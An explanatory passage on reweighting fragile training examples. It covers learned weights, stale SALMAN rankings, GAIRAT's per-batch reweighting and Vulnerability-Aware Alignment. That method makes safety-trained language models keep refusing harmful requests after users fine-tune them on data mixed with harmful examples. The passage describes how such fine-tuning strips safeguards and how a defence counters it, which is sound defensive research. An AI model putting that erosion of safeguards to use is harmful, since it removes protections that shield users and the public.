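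Xu and colleagues applied learned weights to text classifiers in 2022. According to Raina and Gales, the method adjusts the weights of the unaltered texts during training. With learned weights, researchers don't have to decide in advance whether fragile examples are helpful, because the method can raise or lower each weight according to its effect. This takes extra computation, and the result depends on what the method uses to measure that effect.

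A developer who prefers a fixed ranking can at least check the top texts by hand. If the highest weights go to 1% of SST-2's 67,000 training texts, the developer has 670 short reviews to read. Removing every text with a high loss would be quicker, but it would also remove fragile texts that are correctly labelled, which the ranking is meant to find.

### When the ranking goes stale

Training changes the model, so a ranking made beforehand may become inaccurate. SALMAN's fine-tuning procedure sorts the texts and assigns weights, but it has no step for ranking the texts again. Cheng and colleagues also don't say whether they rank the texts on the pretrained model or on one already fine-tuned for the task. The two rankings could differ greatly, because a pretrained model has not yet learned to separate positive reviews from negative ones.

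A stale ranking can harm training by keeping a high weight on the top texts long after the model has become robust to small changes in them. Texts at the bottom have a weight near zero, so the model hardly learns from them, and their weight stays low even if they become fragile later.

GAIRAT avoids the problem by recomputing its weights for every small batch of images, using the attack that adversarial training already runs. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, it weights all examples equally at first, because distance to the decision boundary means little before the network has learned a sensible one. SALMAN needs more computation to update a single batch, because its scores depend on graphs of the whole dataset. Ranking SST-2 took about 11 minutes, so repeating it after each of ten passes through the data would add nearly two hours. Doing the same for MNLI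 would add about 17 hours.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, use a fixed ranking but vary its influence. They study language models that learn to refuse harmful requests but lose this behaviour when a user fine-tunes them, so the perturbation is to the model's weights instead of its input. To find vulnerable examples, they fine-tune a safety-trained model on a general dataset with 10% harmful examples mixed in. They count how often the answer to each safety example turns from safe to harmful, and call an example vulnerable if this happens at least once.

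The developer doesn't know what data a user will bring, so this only works if the same examples are vulnerable under different fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found substantial overlap between the examples forgotten in sentiment, grade-school maths and news topic tasks. The overlap was also large when they varied the share of harmful data from zero to 20%.

They then repeat the safety training, choosing each batch from either the vulnerable or the invulnerable group. For group i, the training objective is

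fᵢ = (1 − λ) × loss + λ × loss after a harmful change to the model's weights

and λ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them. The probability qᵢ of choosing a group changes in proportion to

qᵢ × exp(η fᵢ)

where η sets the speed. Suppose that both groups start at 50%, η is 0.1, and f stays at 2 for the vulnerable group and 1 for the other. After ten updates, the vulnerable group's probability is 73%. If training then pushes its f below that of the other group, the probability starts to fall again.

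Chen and colleagues report that the method made models less harmful after fine-tuning on four tasks while preserving their performance on those tasks. The method weights groups by their current loss, so the vulnerable group loses its priority once the model has learned it well. The groups can still become outdated, because they come from a model trained before the new safety training began.

The same approach could work for fragile texts. A developer could divide the training set by SALMAN score, raise the sampling probability of whichever group currently has the higher loss under small edits, and rank the texts again only occasionally. To decide how often, the developer could measure the correlation between the rankings before and after one pass through the data. One ranking would be enough if the correlation were near 1, but if it were low, the weights would soon apply to the wrong texts.
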